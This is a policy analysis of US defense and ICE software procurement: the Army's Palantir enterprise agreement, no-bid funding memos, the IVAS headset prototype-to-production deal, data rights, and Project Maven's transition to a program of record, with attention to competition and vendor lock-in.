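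### The Army's enterprise agreement

On July 31, 2025, the Army signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir for up to ten years and $10 billion. The U.S. Army (2025) announced that the agreement would replace 75 contracts. Palantir was the main contractor on 15 of them, which the Army classed as prime contracts, and a supplier to other companies on the 60 it classed as related.

The Army can order up to $10 billion under the agreement but has not promised to spend the full amount. According to Defense-Aerospace's *U.S. Army Consolidates Software Buying Under $10B Deal With Palantir* (2025), each program buys only what it can fund, from a catalogue with set unit prices. An office can therefore stop ordering before the Army reaches the limit, but it would still face the cost of switching to a replacement.

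The Army's case for the agreement is that it lowers prices and speeds up purchasing. By ordering directly, the Army avoids the fees that resellers and other contractors added to Palantir's prices, according to Washington Technology's *Palantir signs $10B enterprise agreement with Army* (2025). Combining the demand of many offices should also earn larger discounts. An official told Breaking Defense that the Army could now buy software "a la carte" instead of in one standard package (*Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal*, 2025). Purchases are also faster because offices don't have to negotiate a new contract for each one.

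The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, expected the deal to be "one of many", according to Defense One's *The Army's giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025). The Army later estimated in *Smarter Acquisition* that pooling its software purchases could save up to $5.3 billion over the life of the initial enterprise contracts.

These savings are plausible, since 75 contracts for one company's products will include duplicated fees and paperwork. But they would not show that Palantir's software costs less than a rival's. The Army invited bids online and received one, according to the contract notice reproduced in EnvZone's *$10B Contract Transitions Palantir's Existing Work Under Unified Army Agreement* (2025). The single bid is unsurprising, because the stated purpose was to move Palantir's existing work into a new agreement.

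Fixed unit prices could protect the Army from the low-then-high pricing that Klemperer describes, but only for products in the catalogue. Software prices can also fall, so a price that looked good in 2025 could be a poor one well before the agreement ends in 2035.

Consolidation also changes when the Army reconsiders its choice. Under separate contracts, an office had an occasion to look at rivals each time a contract expired. Offices can still look at rivals under the enterprise agreement, but it does not expire until 2035. The agreement may also matter beyond the Army. According to a March 2026 letter seen by Reuters, DOD made Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses battlefield data and identifies targets, a program of record and put the Army in charge of future contracting with the company.

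### The "Funding Palantir" memo

On August 4, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued a one-page memo, "Funding Palantir". He told DOD's acquisition chief and comptroller to fund up to $243.9 million of Palantir services through March 31, 2027, and to work with the military departments on funding options through December 2028, "as needed". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (2026) quotes these instructions. Feinberg credited the software with helping DOD and its main contractors understand delays in producing and maintaining munitions and the vehicles that deliver them.

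He did not identify the products, the contract or the source of the money. He also gave no legal reason for skipping competition, such as urgency or the lack of another capable supplier (Defense One, *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, 2026).

A department official told DefenseScoop that the memo was "standard practice". The official linked it to Business Operators for National Defense, a program begun in February 2026 that places private-sector executives in military procurement. The official also said that DOD "routinely" issues similar memos about other companies, but declined to name any.

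Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the law requires competition by default. A contracting officer who departs from it must justify the decision in writing and certify that the justification is accurate and complete. Williams said the memo's omission of this requirement suggested officials either did not know about it or saw no need to repeat it, according to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*. But he accepted that the memo might only be a request for ideas.

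Williams's caution seems right. A deputy secretary can tell staff to find money without awarding a contract, and the contracting officer would write the justification later. The Next Web treats that justification as the test of whether the purchase is lawful, which would be useful if DOD signed a new contract without competition. But an order within the scope of an existing single-vendor agreement normally needs no new competition, so if the offices involved can order through the Army's agreement, DOD might not have to write a justification at all.

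The memo also does not indicate how DOD would decide whether the software was worth $243.9 million. Feinberg wrote that the software was already improving processes, but he gave no measurements. Once senior leaders have named the vendor, staff have less reason to look for evidence that another product would do better.

Palantir has received about $3.2 billion in federal contract obligations since 2024, roughly half of it through contracts awarded without competition, according to figures in Defense One. Across the government, such contracts rose from 12.6% of awards in the first half of 2025 to 14.8% in the first half of 2026. Palantir may face rival bids even less often than its share suggests, because official records can list a purchase with only one bidder as competitive, as they did for the Army's June 2025 order.

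### ICE cancels a competition for visa tracking

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, records its visa checks in the Visa Security Program Tracking System. The company Steampunk had maintained the system since 2021 under an order it won in a competition among small businesses. In April 2026, ICE forecast a new five-year support contract worth $5 million to $10 million, again reserved for small businesses (HigherGov, *VSPTS (Visa Security Program Tracking System)*, 2026). It planned to choose the winner by September 26.

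Kimery (2026), in *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry*, reported on October 9 that ICE had cancelled its visa-vetting competition and decided to move the work to Foundry, a Palantir data platform. ICE's five-page justification, published two days earlier, gave no cost or schedule for the move and no evaluation of why it had chosen Palantir, according to Tang (2026), in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*. Steampunk received $1.65 million to keep the old system running for up to two years while ICE looks for a contractor for the move.

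Steampunk was the incumbent, and its application was installed and working, but ICE already used Palantir's platform for other work and chose to move the application there. Palantir gained from work it could not have won directly, because a company of its size cannot bid as the main contractor for a small-business contract.

ICE had some reason to want fewer separate systems. It had spent more than $150 million on its own analytics platform, RAVEn, and began shutting it down after poor results. Inspectors found that agents in six of the eleven field offices they examined had largely stopped using it. Tang thinks consolidating on a platform that already works is sound engineering.

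The move could also carry old errors into the new system. In 2022, the department's inspector general sampled 120 visa files and found that 13 lacked enough support for the analysts' conclusions. Failed data transfers had also left some case notes incomplete. All three of the inspector general's recommendations were still open in October 2026. According to Tang, ICE's justification includes no plan to verify the records after they arrive. A competition would not have guaranteed such a check, but ICE would have had to write a statement of the work for bidders and could have required the check in it.

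### Does a platform already paid for make competition wasteful?

An agency that already has a platform can often add an application for less than a rival would charge for a separate system. The agency should leave the platform's original price out of this comparison because it cannot recover that money. Each new competition can then look like a waste of time, but the comparison does not account for how every added application makes the platform harder to leave.

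Suppose an agency saves $3 million by putting an application on its existing platform, but the move adds $4 million to the cost of leaving later. If nothing else limits the price, the vendor can raise it by up to $4 million at renewal, which could leave the agency $1 million worse off. The office responsible for the application sees the saving, but a different office may negotiate the renewal.

The argument for staying on the platform is stronger if a contract limits future prices, or if the agency can export its data and applications cheaply. It also depends on an estimate of the initial saving. ICE did not publish one for visa tracking, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cancelled competition would have been wasteful.

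Earlier ICE purchases show how one award can strengthen the case for the next. When the agency chose Palantir to build ImmigrationOS in 2025, it argued that no other vendor had "the infrastructure in place" to deliver a prototype within six months. Palantir had supplied ICE's case management system since 2014, according to WIRED's *ICE is paying Palantir $30 million to build ImmigrationOS surveillance platform*. In another justification, ICE expected Palantir to finish a replacement system in ten months and competitors to take 18 to 24, according to Biometric Update's *ICE Advances Sole Source Deal With Palantir For New Surveillance Backbone*. Palantir's lead may partly reflect a better product, but it probably also comes from already being ICE's supplier.

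Speed is a less convincing reason to skip bidding in the visa case. ICE has arranged to keep the old system for up to two years, about as long as the slowest delivery time it rejected in the earlier purchase. The two projects differ, but if ICE can wait two years to switch systems, it probably has time to ask for bids.

ICE has run a quick competition for other work. In August 2026 it withdrew a plan to give a data analytics contract to Thomson Reuters Special Services without competition, after companies objected. *TRSS Wins $125M ICE Data Analytics BPA* (Smith, 2026) reported that by September 21 ICE had held a competition and the same company had won a five-year agreement worth $125 million. The original choice may have been right and the competition may have changed nothing, or the company may have made a better offer because it faced rivals. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing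 the price in the abandoned plan.

Agencies use the same reasoning to keep other vendors. Biometric Update's *ICE moves to keep Parsons embedded in HSI overseas biometric alert program* reports that ICE justified keeping Parsons on the grounds that the company had built and supported the existing system. The Army argued similarly in 2015 that opening individual DCGS-A orders to competition would raise costs and cause delays. Palantir was an outside vendor at the time, but the Army later bought its software.

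RAVEn is the clearest evidence that past spending alone does not entrench a system. ICE had paid for that platform too, but many agents stopped using it, and the agency abandoned it. Daily use and connections to other systems seem to protect an incumbent more than the money already spent. An agency that wants to keep its options open could therefore estimate, before moving each application in, the cost of moving it out again.

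## The Army's augmented-reality headset and other transaction agreements

Microsoft became the only supplier of the Army's augmented-reality headset through a more routine process than Palantir, which had to sue before the Army would consider its software. Microsoft built prototypes under an other transaction agreement (OTA), and the Army then gave it a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion without a new competition. The headset, called the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), combined goggles, a body-worn computer and a radio. It showed soldiers maps, night-vision images and the view from a rifle's sight, and early prototypes could also translate text and help identify people. The Army bought nearly 10,000 headsets but never fielded them.

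### How a prototype becomes a production deal

The rules are in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. Congress enacted them in 2015 and has amended them almost every year since.

The work must first count as a prototype project. The definition is broad, and since 2022 it has expressly included a pilot that applies commercial technology to defense, so a trial of a finished AI service can qualify. One of four conditions must also hold:

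- a nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution plays a significant part,
- every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor,
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost, or
- the agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

A firm is "nontraditional" if, for at least a year, it has held no DOD contract subject to the government's full cost accounting standards. Firms of any size can qualify, and Microsoft does. The conditions probably exclude few projects. GAO found that about 94% of OTA money in fiscal years 2021 to 2024 went to agreements in which a nontraditional contractor had a significant role, though DOD does not know how much of the money those contractors received.

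Officials must choose the participants competitively "to the maximum extent practicable", which allows exceptions. But an office that skips the competition loses the option of making the follow-on award.

The firm must then complete the prototype successfully, and DOD decides whether it has. The statute does not define success, and it requires neither a minimum test score nor an independent tester's agreement. If the firm belongs to a consortium, a standing group of companies that compete for an agency's projects, the other members need not have finished their projects. Officials can write a stricter definition of success into the agreement, but they have to negotiate it.

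DOD can then make the follow-on award, and since December 2022 it can do so even if its original request for proposals did not mention production. A company that ignores a small prototype competition may therefore not know it is also giving up its chance at a much larger order.

Congress changed the approval rules for follow-on awards at the same time. When the Army made its award to Microsoft in 2021, an under secretary of defense had to approve in writing any follow-on above $500 million, and Congress had to receive 30 days' notice. Now an official such as the Army's acquisition chief can approve a follow-on of any size. If it exceeds $100 million, the official must find it essential to critical national security objectives and notify Congress when making the award, so lawmakers no longer have a month to object beforehand.

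Outside scrutiny of the company can also be limited. Agreements worth more than $5 million must normally let GAO examine the company's records. Firms are exempt if they had no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year, and these are often the firms DOD knows least about.

### Orders before test results

Microsoft received its $479 million prototype agreement in 2018 (Gill, 2021, *Army awards Microsoft contract worth up to $21.9B for IVAS*). The Army planned four successive versions in two years, a schedule GAO called aggressive in June 2020 (DoD OIG, 2022, *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System*). An Army engineering command considered the headset's 15 critical technologies mature, but the Pentagon's research office rated the risk as high.

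Soldiers and marines tried the second version in late 2019. The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, DOT&E, reported that regular troops mostly liked it, while Army Rangers and Special Forces thought most functions were no better than the equipment they already had. Poor sensors prevented some navigation at night, and the shock of firing a rifle sometimes blanked the screen.

The main tests and spending decisions came in this order:

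| Date | Test | Spending decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None yet | Prototype OTA worth $479 million |
| October–November 2019 | Soldiers and marines try the second version | |
| October–November 2020 | An Army company tries the third version, the first built for military use | |
| December 2020 | | The Pentagon lets the Army buy up to 10,000 of the fourth version |
| March 31, 2021 | | Production OTA worth up to $21.9 billion |
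| April and July 2021 | Soldiers try the fourth version, and the Army postpones its operational test | |
| March 2022 | Soldiers try a corrected fourth version | Congress withholds $350 million until the operational test is complete |
| May–June 2022 | Operational demonstration of version 1.0 | |
| December 2022 | | The Army orders a redesign, version 1.2, under the production OTA |
| August 2024 | Two infantry squads try version 1.2 | |
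| April 2025 | The Army cancels the operational assessment of version 1.2 | About $1.4 billion obligated to date |

The Army signed the production agreement 19 days before soldiers began testing the fourth version, which it had intended to be ready for production. It credited the OTA and the middle-tier pathway with speeding up the program. In its announcement, it said the partnership with Microsoft had "redefined the timeline" for a major defense program.

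According to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, the Pentagon approved the December 2020 purchase on condition that the Army verify its corrections of the earlier faults before operational testing and fielding. This protected soldiers from going into combat with a faulty headset, but the Army could still spend money on headsets before it knew whether the corrections worked. Congress was more cautious and cut more than $230 million from the program's 2021 funding.

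The $21.9 billion figure overstates what the Army had committed to. The ten-year agreement set fixed prices and gave the Army five years to place orders. The Army told the inspector general the figure was a ceiling that included possible sales to other services and foreign militaries. By April 2025 it had obligated about 6% of that amount. The permission to buy 10,000 headsets mattered more in practice, and it also came before the fourth version was tested.

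### A measure of success without a threshold

The Army had made soldiers' acceptance of the headset a core measure of the project and surveyed them after each major test. But the inspector general found in April 2022 that officials had never set a minimum level of acceptance. No survey result could therefore stop production. The inspector general warned that the Army might waste up to $21.88 billion on equipment that soldiers did not want to use.

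The Army refused to adopt a general policy of setting minimum levels of user acceptance. It argued that acceptance depends on fatigue, weather and familiarity with older equipment, and that soldiers had at first disliked night-vision goggles and machine guns. These are fair objections to relying on a survey alone, but weaker reasons for having no minimum, since the Army could have combined survey scores with measures of soldiers' performance.

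The operational demonstration in 2022 provided such measures. Breaking Defense (2021) reported that the Army had moved this test from September 2021 to May 2022, and the first fielding to September 2022. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its usual equipment. DOT&E found that it was more successful with its usual equipment. When soldiers did live-fire exercises in pairs, those wearing the headset hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, headache or eyestrain.

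DOT&E later said it could not determine even from this test whether version 1.0 was effective, because the headsets did not represent the production model. The Army still planned to buy 5,000 of version 1.0 and 5,000 of version 1.1, which had a better low-light sensor, while Microsoft designed version 1.2.

### The redesign, the new contractor and the new competition

In December 2022 the Army put version 1.2 on the rapid prototyping pathway. The headset had in effect gone back to the design stage, but DOT&E reported that Microsoft got the work under the existing production OTA. The follow-on award therefore gave Microsoft the redesign as well as production of the headset it had already built, without a competition in which a rival could offer a better design.

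Microsoft delivered more than 400 prototypes of version 1.2. An Army spokesperson told Task & Purpose that they had improved enough but were too expensive to produce at scale. In February 2025 Microsoft asked to transfer the contract to the weapons company Anduril, and the Army agreed in April. According to DOT&E, the Army also cancelled the operational assessment planned for that month, ended production and invited companies to propose a successor, called Soldier Borne Mission Command.

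The Army opened the successor to its IVAS headset to competition. It planned to collect short written proposals, watch hardware demonstrations in May and sign prototype agreements in late August, according to Defense Daily's *Army Plans To Award Prototype Deals For IVAS Follow-On Effort*. In September 2025, it selected Anduril to develop prototypes. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army to place nearly 10,000 IVAS headsets in storage* reports that Anduril had not yet produced a prototype for the program and was showing a headset it had developed independently. Testers were using IVAS version 1.2 as a substitute.

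GAO reported in June 2026 that three acquisition efforts over eight years had produced no operational capability. The Army will store the nearly 10,000 version 1.0 and 1.1 headsets and may use some for testing. GAO calls them obsolete, according to Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee wants to examine the successor more closely to avoid repeating the mistakes, Defense Daily reports.

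Microsoft had an exclusive position for four years, but the Army was not locked in by the usual definition. Soldiers still had their old night-vision equipment and preferred it, so giving up the IVAS headset required little retraining or data conversion, though the Army did lose money and time. An exclusive position would be harder to end with an AI tool that thousands of people use every day, because switching would require more retraining and data conversion.

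### How often prototypes lead to production

DOD committed $62.9 billion through prototype and production OTAs in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, 90% of it for prototypes. Few large programs seem to follow the route IVAS took. GAO sampled 18 weapon efforts, not including IVAS, and only two planned to use the follow-on authority, while ten chose ordinary contracts without it. Four had not decided.

The figures do not show that OTAs generally lock in vendors. Most prototypes may never reach the stage at which lock-in could occur. At the Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for the military, GAO had earlier found that only 62 of 450 prototype agreements from 2016 to 2023 had led to production. Some of the rest may still have been under way.

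But the sample does not show that competition usually returns after the prototype either, because GAO's categories describe which legal authority a program used. An ordinary contract can also go to the prototype's maker without rival bids. The sample is a poor guide to AI as well, because it covers air defenses, long-range weapons and space systems. Officials told GAO that the follow-on authority is easier to use for smaller projects, such as software applications, than for large weapons that still need factories and maintenance plans. AI tools may therefore take this route more often than the sample suggests.

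Software can also move to production after serious delays. DOD awarded a prototype OTA for the National Background Investigation Services, a background-investigation system, in 2018 and planned full deployment for 2019. The system ran late, but the responsible agency awarded a production OTA in 2021 and had obligated $324 million by April 2025. GAO had also found that the agency lacked a reliable schedule and cost estimate.

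Nobody can say how common such cases are, because DOD has no reliable count of the prototypes that reach production. Its records on consortia, which handled about half of the money for prototypes, are also incomplete. In 2023 and 2024, about 16% of the relevant entries named the organisation managing the consortium instead of the company that did the work. Researchers therefore lack the data to measure how often a prototype's maker keeps the business, as Greenstein did for mainframes.

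An OTA can also make it easier for the vendor to leave. Under an ordinary contract, the government can end the deal on its own, but the contractor generally cannot. Officials told GAO that some OTAs let either side withdraw. An agency that uses a model through the vendor's cloud could then lose the service and still bear the cost of switching to another. DOD used prototype OTAs for its 2025 agreements with AI laboratories, so whether those laboratories can withdraw depends on how the agreements are worded.

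### Data rights and the last competition

Ordinary defense contracts come with default data rights, but OTAs do not. Under an ordinary contract, DOD gets unlimited rights to technical data that it alone paid to develop, and narrower rights to data that a company developed at its own expense. Programs can negotiate different terms, but DOD may not accept less than a legal minimum called limited rights.

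Officials have the most bargaining power while several companies are still competing for the prototype. If officials plan to use the follow-on authority, this may be the project's only competition. After a company completes the prototype, they can still threaten to open production to others, but doing so would lose the time they hoped to save. The company knows this and can charge more for any rights the original agreement left out.

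Programs that leave the matter until later can end up depending on single suppliers for some maintenance. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) found this in all five programs it examined, which were two fighter aircraft, a warship, a submarine and the Army's Stryker combat vehicle. The cause was a lack of technical data or of the rights to use it. GAO did not examine OTAs separately, and its cases are mostly hardware, but the bargaining problem is similar.

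The Army had tried several times to buy unlimited data rights for the basic Stryker vehicle and failed. In 2024 it signed a five-year support contract with the manufacturer, without competition, for about $534 million. For a new gun system on the same vehicle, the Army rated bidders higher if they offered more data rights, and it obtained a complete technical data package. The comparison is imperfect because the gun system was a smaller and newer project, but it fits the view that rights are easier to get while companies are competing.

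The problem extends beyond these five programs. DOD surveyed more than 200 programs that were already maintaining equipment in service, and half reported gaps in data or rights that hindered competition or the government's own repairs. They said most of their justifications for buying from a single source rested on such gaps. Nearly half thought companies asked an unreasonable price for the missing data or rights.

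Officials should not demand every right at the start, because they may not know which data they will need, and GAO was told that excessive demands can raise prices or persuade companies not to bid. One compromise is a priced option, which lets the agency fix the price during the competition and buy the rights only if it needs them. For an AI tool, useful rights might cover the agency's own records, its users' corrections and the results of its evaluations. A company is much less likely to hand over a model it developed with private money.

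Agencies also need to check that the documents they receive match the rights in their contracts. Two officials on the F/A-18 fighter program sampled 5% of the documents in each delivery and rejected the whole delivery if they found an error. They sent back about 80% of deliveries because the manufacturer had marked documents with improper restrictions. An office without staff for this work could pay for data and later find that it cannot share the data.

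### The 2025 orders

The government has made OTAs more common without giving them standard terms. In March 2025, the Secretary of Defense made them the default for the software pathway, and in April an executive order directed DOD to prefer them more widely. Officials on several of GAO's 18 efforts said OTAs had saved them two or three months in choosing contractors or getting approval. But DOD's own guide calls it a myth that OTAs are always faster, because every term is negotiable.

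The orders also depend on having enough skilled officials. One part of DOD told GAO that it had turned down some requests for production OTAs because it lacked experienced staff. Ordinary contracts come with standard clauses on costs, termination and data, but OTAs do not, so an inexperienced official may not notice that something is missing. If the program is too small for mandatory operational tests, one of the missing terms may be a requirement to test the system.

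A bill called the FoRGED Act would have let DOD award a production OTA without any prototype. Contracting officials told GAO that this could attract more new companies but would remove the stage where DOD tests whether the technology works. Congress had not made the change by September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*.

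In November 2025, as part of its acquisition reforms, DOD moved to protect competition by requiring two qualified sources. The follow-on law permits this by allowing an agency to make production awards to more than one participant. However, funding a second headset team on the scale of Microsoft's prototype agreement would have cost the Army roughly another $479 million, about a third of what it eventually spent on IVAS. The Army would then have had another design to turn to in 2022, although both teams might have failed on the same immature technology.

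It is too early to tell whether programs will comply. GAO noted in 2026 that DOD had struggled to carry out earlier reforms meant to speed up weapons programs. A second source for software must also be able to take over the work, and even a fully qualified company cannot easily do that without the agency's data and permission to use it.

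## Project Maven: from pilot to program of record

Project Maven is DOD's best-known AI program. Unlike the IVAS headset, it had staff who relied on it before most of its formal structure was in place. DOD began Maven in 2017 to find people and objects in drone video. Its main product is now the Maven Smart System, map-based software from Palantir that commanders use to choose and strike targets. When the deputy defense secretary ordered in March 2026 that the software become a program of record, US forces were already using it in a war with Iran.

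### A trial without written requirements

In 2017, military drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days looking at the feeds, according to congressional testimony by DOD's chief digital and AI officer (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Maven's engineers thought image-recognition models could search the video and alert an analyst when something important appeared.

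Google was an early supplier but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against working on military AI, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* reports that Google then adopted principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. Palantir joined shortly afterwards and has been Maven's main industry partner since. Maven was about a year old when Google left, so few military operations can have depended on Google's work.

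The models were useful, but analysts still had to move between eight disconnected screens. Stanley told Congress that Maven's team therefore placed engineers alongside the users to study how they made decisions. The Maven Smart System grew out of this work. It combines data on one map, and by 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target in live video. The user can select the target, compare the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or other weapon that could hit it, order the strike, and watch the result in the same program.

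DOD set out to buy models that label video but ended up with software that people use to do the whole job. That software is much harder to replace than the models would have been.

Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery and runs part of Maven, told GAO that DOD wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible and first funded the program without well-defined or documented requirements. Maven's managers used the Agile method, in which developers deliver software in short cycles, and expected vendors to deliver something new every week. But officials could not hold vendors to these weekly deliveries because the early contracts lacked clear requirements. NGA has since begun adding measures of model performance before it awards follow-on contracts.

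A loose first contract was defensible because officials could hardly have known in 2017 what accuracy to demand. But they could have required vendors to record how often their models missed an object or flagged the wrong one, which would have given later contracts a baseline.

Data rights caused trouble for longer. Before awarding a contract, NGA officials found it hard to judge which rights they would need to keep future competition possible. They held a two-day meeting of lawyers, program staff and contracting staff to work out suitable language, but still wanted more training on intellectual property clauses for AI. Later contracts had more specific terms, but by then the officials had probably lost some of the bargaining power they had before the first award.

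Officials thought other methods had worked well. They gave several AI vendors relatively small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. They involved computer scientists, testers and cybersecurity experts in the main decisions, and they studied costs over time to estimate what it would take to sustain the system. GAO based these lessons on officials' accounts and did not measure whether the software improved. The lessons also come from NGA's imagery program, and DOD bought Palantir's platform in a different way.

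### Two programs called Maven

In 2022, the Biden administration divided Maven between offices. NGA took the geospatial work, including the image-recognition models. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) paid for licences to the Maven Smart System and managed its text functions, and the under secretary for intelligence kept some duties. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, reported in October that Congress was holding up the handover.

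NGA's part of Maven became a program of record in 2023, so the 2026 announcements seemed to give Maven the same status twice. The second designation covers the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform. DOD has not explained how the two transitions differ. A Pentagon official declined to comment when reporters asked, citing operations security, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, told DefenseScoop that in theory nothing would change for NGA's program, but that she intended to check.

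### From $480 million to $1.275 billion

In May 2024, the Army awarded Palantir a five-year, CDAO-funded contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System. HigherGov lists it as a FAR production contract that followed a successful prototype OTA. The Army held no competition and received one bid. If DOD used the same follow-on authority as it did for the IVAS headset, the last competition took place before Palantir built the prototype.

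A Palantir executive told reporters that the contract would take the software from experimentation into production, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). DOD's announcement, reproduced in AFCEA's *Army Contracts Artificial Intelligence Targeting System*, described the same purchase as a "prototype", although thousands of people at five regional and functional commands were about to receive the software.

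The first order was for $153 million. *Palantir Wins $480 Million Army Contract For Maven AI Technology* (Chowdhry, 2024) reports that CDAO also gave Palantir a $33 million prototype OTA to connect other companies' tools to the platform. Defense Daily's *Contract Award Palantir USG Inc* records a separate $99.8 million contract for more licences, support and hardware through September 2029. DOD bought these through a commercial solutions opening, a procedure for inviting proposals for commercial technology. It had obligated $70.7 million of the $99.8 million by September 2025, according to a federal spending record republished by Voidly.

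In May 2025, DOD raised the ceiling of the main contract by $795 million. An Army official said DOD was anticipating future demand and that the increase would shorten the time needed to get licences, but that "no acquisition decisions have been made", according to DefenseScoop's *'Growing demand' sparks DOD to raise Palantir's Maven contract* (2025). Maven had more than 20,000 active users at the time, over twice as many as in January.

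The Maven contract has a ceiling of $1.275 billion, according to DOD's announcements. DOD awarded $480 million in 2024, and the 2025 notice, reprinted in ClearanceJobs' *Defense Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*, adds $795 million to the same contract. Most reports round the total to $1.3 billion. Some mistakenly give it as $13 billion, probably because of a lost decimal point. By late September 2025, DOD had obligated about $293 million, or 23% of the ceiling.

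### What the new status changes

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told DOD to make the Maven Smart System a program of record before the fiscal year ended on September 30. His four-page memo contains almost two dozen tasks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The main changes are as follows:

| | Before the memo | Under the memo |
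|---|---|---|
| Money | CDAO paid for licences | A dedicated budget line and a place in the five-year plan |
| Responsible office | CDAO and NGA shared the work | A CDAO program office, at least for now |
| Security approval | NGA | The under secretary for research and engineering |
| Contracts | Separate Maven contracts, awarded by the Army | The Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir |
| Training and upkeep | No formal training program | The military services are expected to plan for both |

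The budget line should end the yearly search for money, but sources disagree about the size of the fiscal 2027 request. CSIS reports that DOD asked for $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management platform. More than $1.5 billion of the request is for access to Maven, according to a DefenseScoop report summarised in PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. Both treat the money as a request for 2027, whereas ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* spreads the $2.3 billion over five years. A one-year request of $1.5 billion for Maven would exceed the entire ceiling of the 2024 contract. Over five years, the same sum would be about $300 million a year, not much more than DOD had recently been spending.

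The Army already awarded Maven's contracts, but moving them to the enterprise agreement would remove two limits that could force DOD to reconsider its choice of vendor. The 2024 contract has its own ceiling and expires in May 2029, while the enterprise agreement, which covers all of Palantir's products, has a much higher ceiling and runs until 2035.

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that the military services do not plan training and maintenance for a system until they see that it is a program of record. In her view, this is why Maven lacked formal training and enough computing power. Once a system has the designation, the services know that they have to provide for it themselves.

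Feinberg also wrote that the designation would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability for performance. Neither DefenseScoop nor Bloomberg (2026) reports which tests he had in mind or what would happen if the software failed one. He wrote that the under secretary for research and engineering should adjust the timetable if the under secretary finds that a transition task would harm delivery of the software to its users. A security review or test could therefore be delayed while DOD continues to add users. The same under secretary now formally accepts the system's security risks, so one official has to weigh fast delivery against security.

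A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the rushed transition had probably left security flaws, but offered no specific evidence. Four commands confirmed that they had received the memo and did not report any problems. Northern Command, which defends North America, expected no disruption and welcomed the long-term stability.

### The September deadline

DOD does not appear to have announced that it finished the transition on time. In his May testimony, Stanley still described it as under way. In September he publicly discussed new uses for Maven, and in October the Marine Corps announced a wider licence, but neither statement shows whether the transition was finished. In November DOD renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America, so the parent organization of the program office named in the memo now has a new name.

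Whether Maven counts as a program of record also depends on the definition. Under the DAU glossary's main definition, a program qualifies by appearing in the five-year plan. DOD had included Maven in its budget request by April 2026, so Maven may have met that test well before September. Moving the contracts, security approval and staff duties is separate work, and outsiders cannot see how much of it DOD has done.

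Maven's use has spread regardless of its formal status. By March 2026, every combatant command (the headquarters that run US operations by region or function) was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Stanley reported more than 50,000 users in May. That is at least two and a half times the figure a year earlier, but fewer than the roughly 80,000 that CSIS had calculated from Palantir's claim that its user base doubles every six months. Stanley wants to extend the system to over three million people across DOD.

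Access to Maven has widened in the Marine Corps. In August 2025, the service's licence covered only certain units on one secret network. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a new agreement from October 1, 2026 lets every command, including the reserves, use Maven on any network it is authorised to access. About 5,500 Marines had used the system in one month that summer. The Marine Corps has also replaced manual filing of situation reports with an application inside Maven, which DefenseScoop reports is mandatory. A rival product would now have to handle these required reports as well as win over users.

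### Does use in war count as proof?

Maven's supporters can cite far more real use than most AI purchases get. Officials credit it with helping to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within the first 96 hours of the war. By May, Stanley put the total at more than 13,000. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS.

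These figures are good evidence that the software works at scale and saves labour, but much weaker evidence that it is accurate. A count of targets does not show how many the system identified wrongly, how often analysts corrected it, or whether they had enough time to do so. Stanley's claims about speed are also hard to interpret. He told Congress that Maven had compressed targeting "from days into seconds" and, a page later, that it had cut the time to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. He may have meant different steps, but he did not explain how DOD measured either one.

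The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* argues that many claims about the technology's effectiveness "remain untested" and warns that errors can lead forces to mistake civilians for targets. DOD may hold classified test results that would answer this criticism. If so, it could publish overall error rates without revealing particular targets. Combat use cannot replace testing, because people in a war can rarely compare the system's choices with a known correct answer.

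Popularity is even weaker evidence, although it does distinguish Maven from the IVAS headset. Probasco said that Maven is growing because people like it. Their approval suggests that it is easier to use than the eight or nine systems it replaced. But most users have had no chance to try another company's platform, so DOD cannot conclude from their approval whether one would be better.

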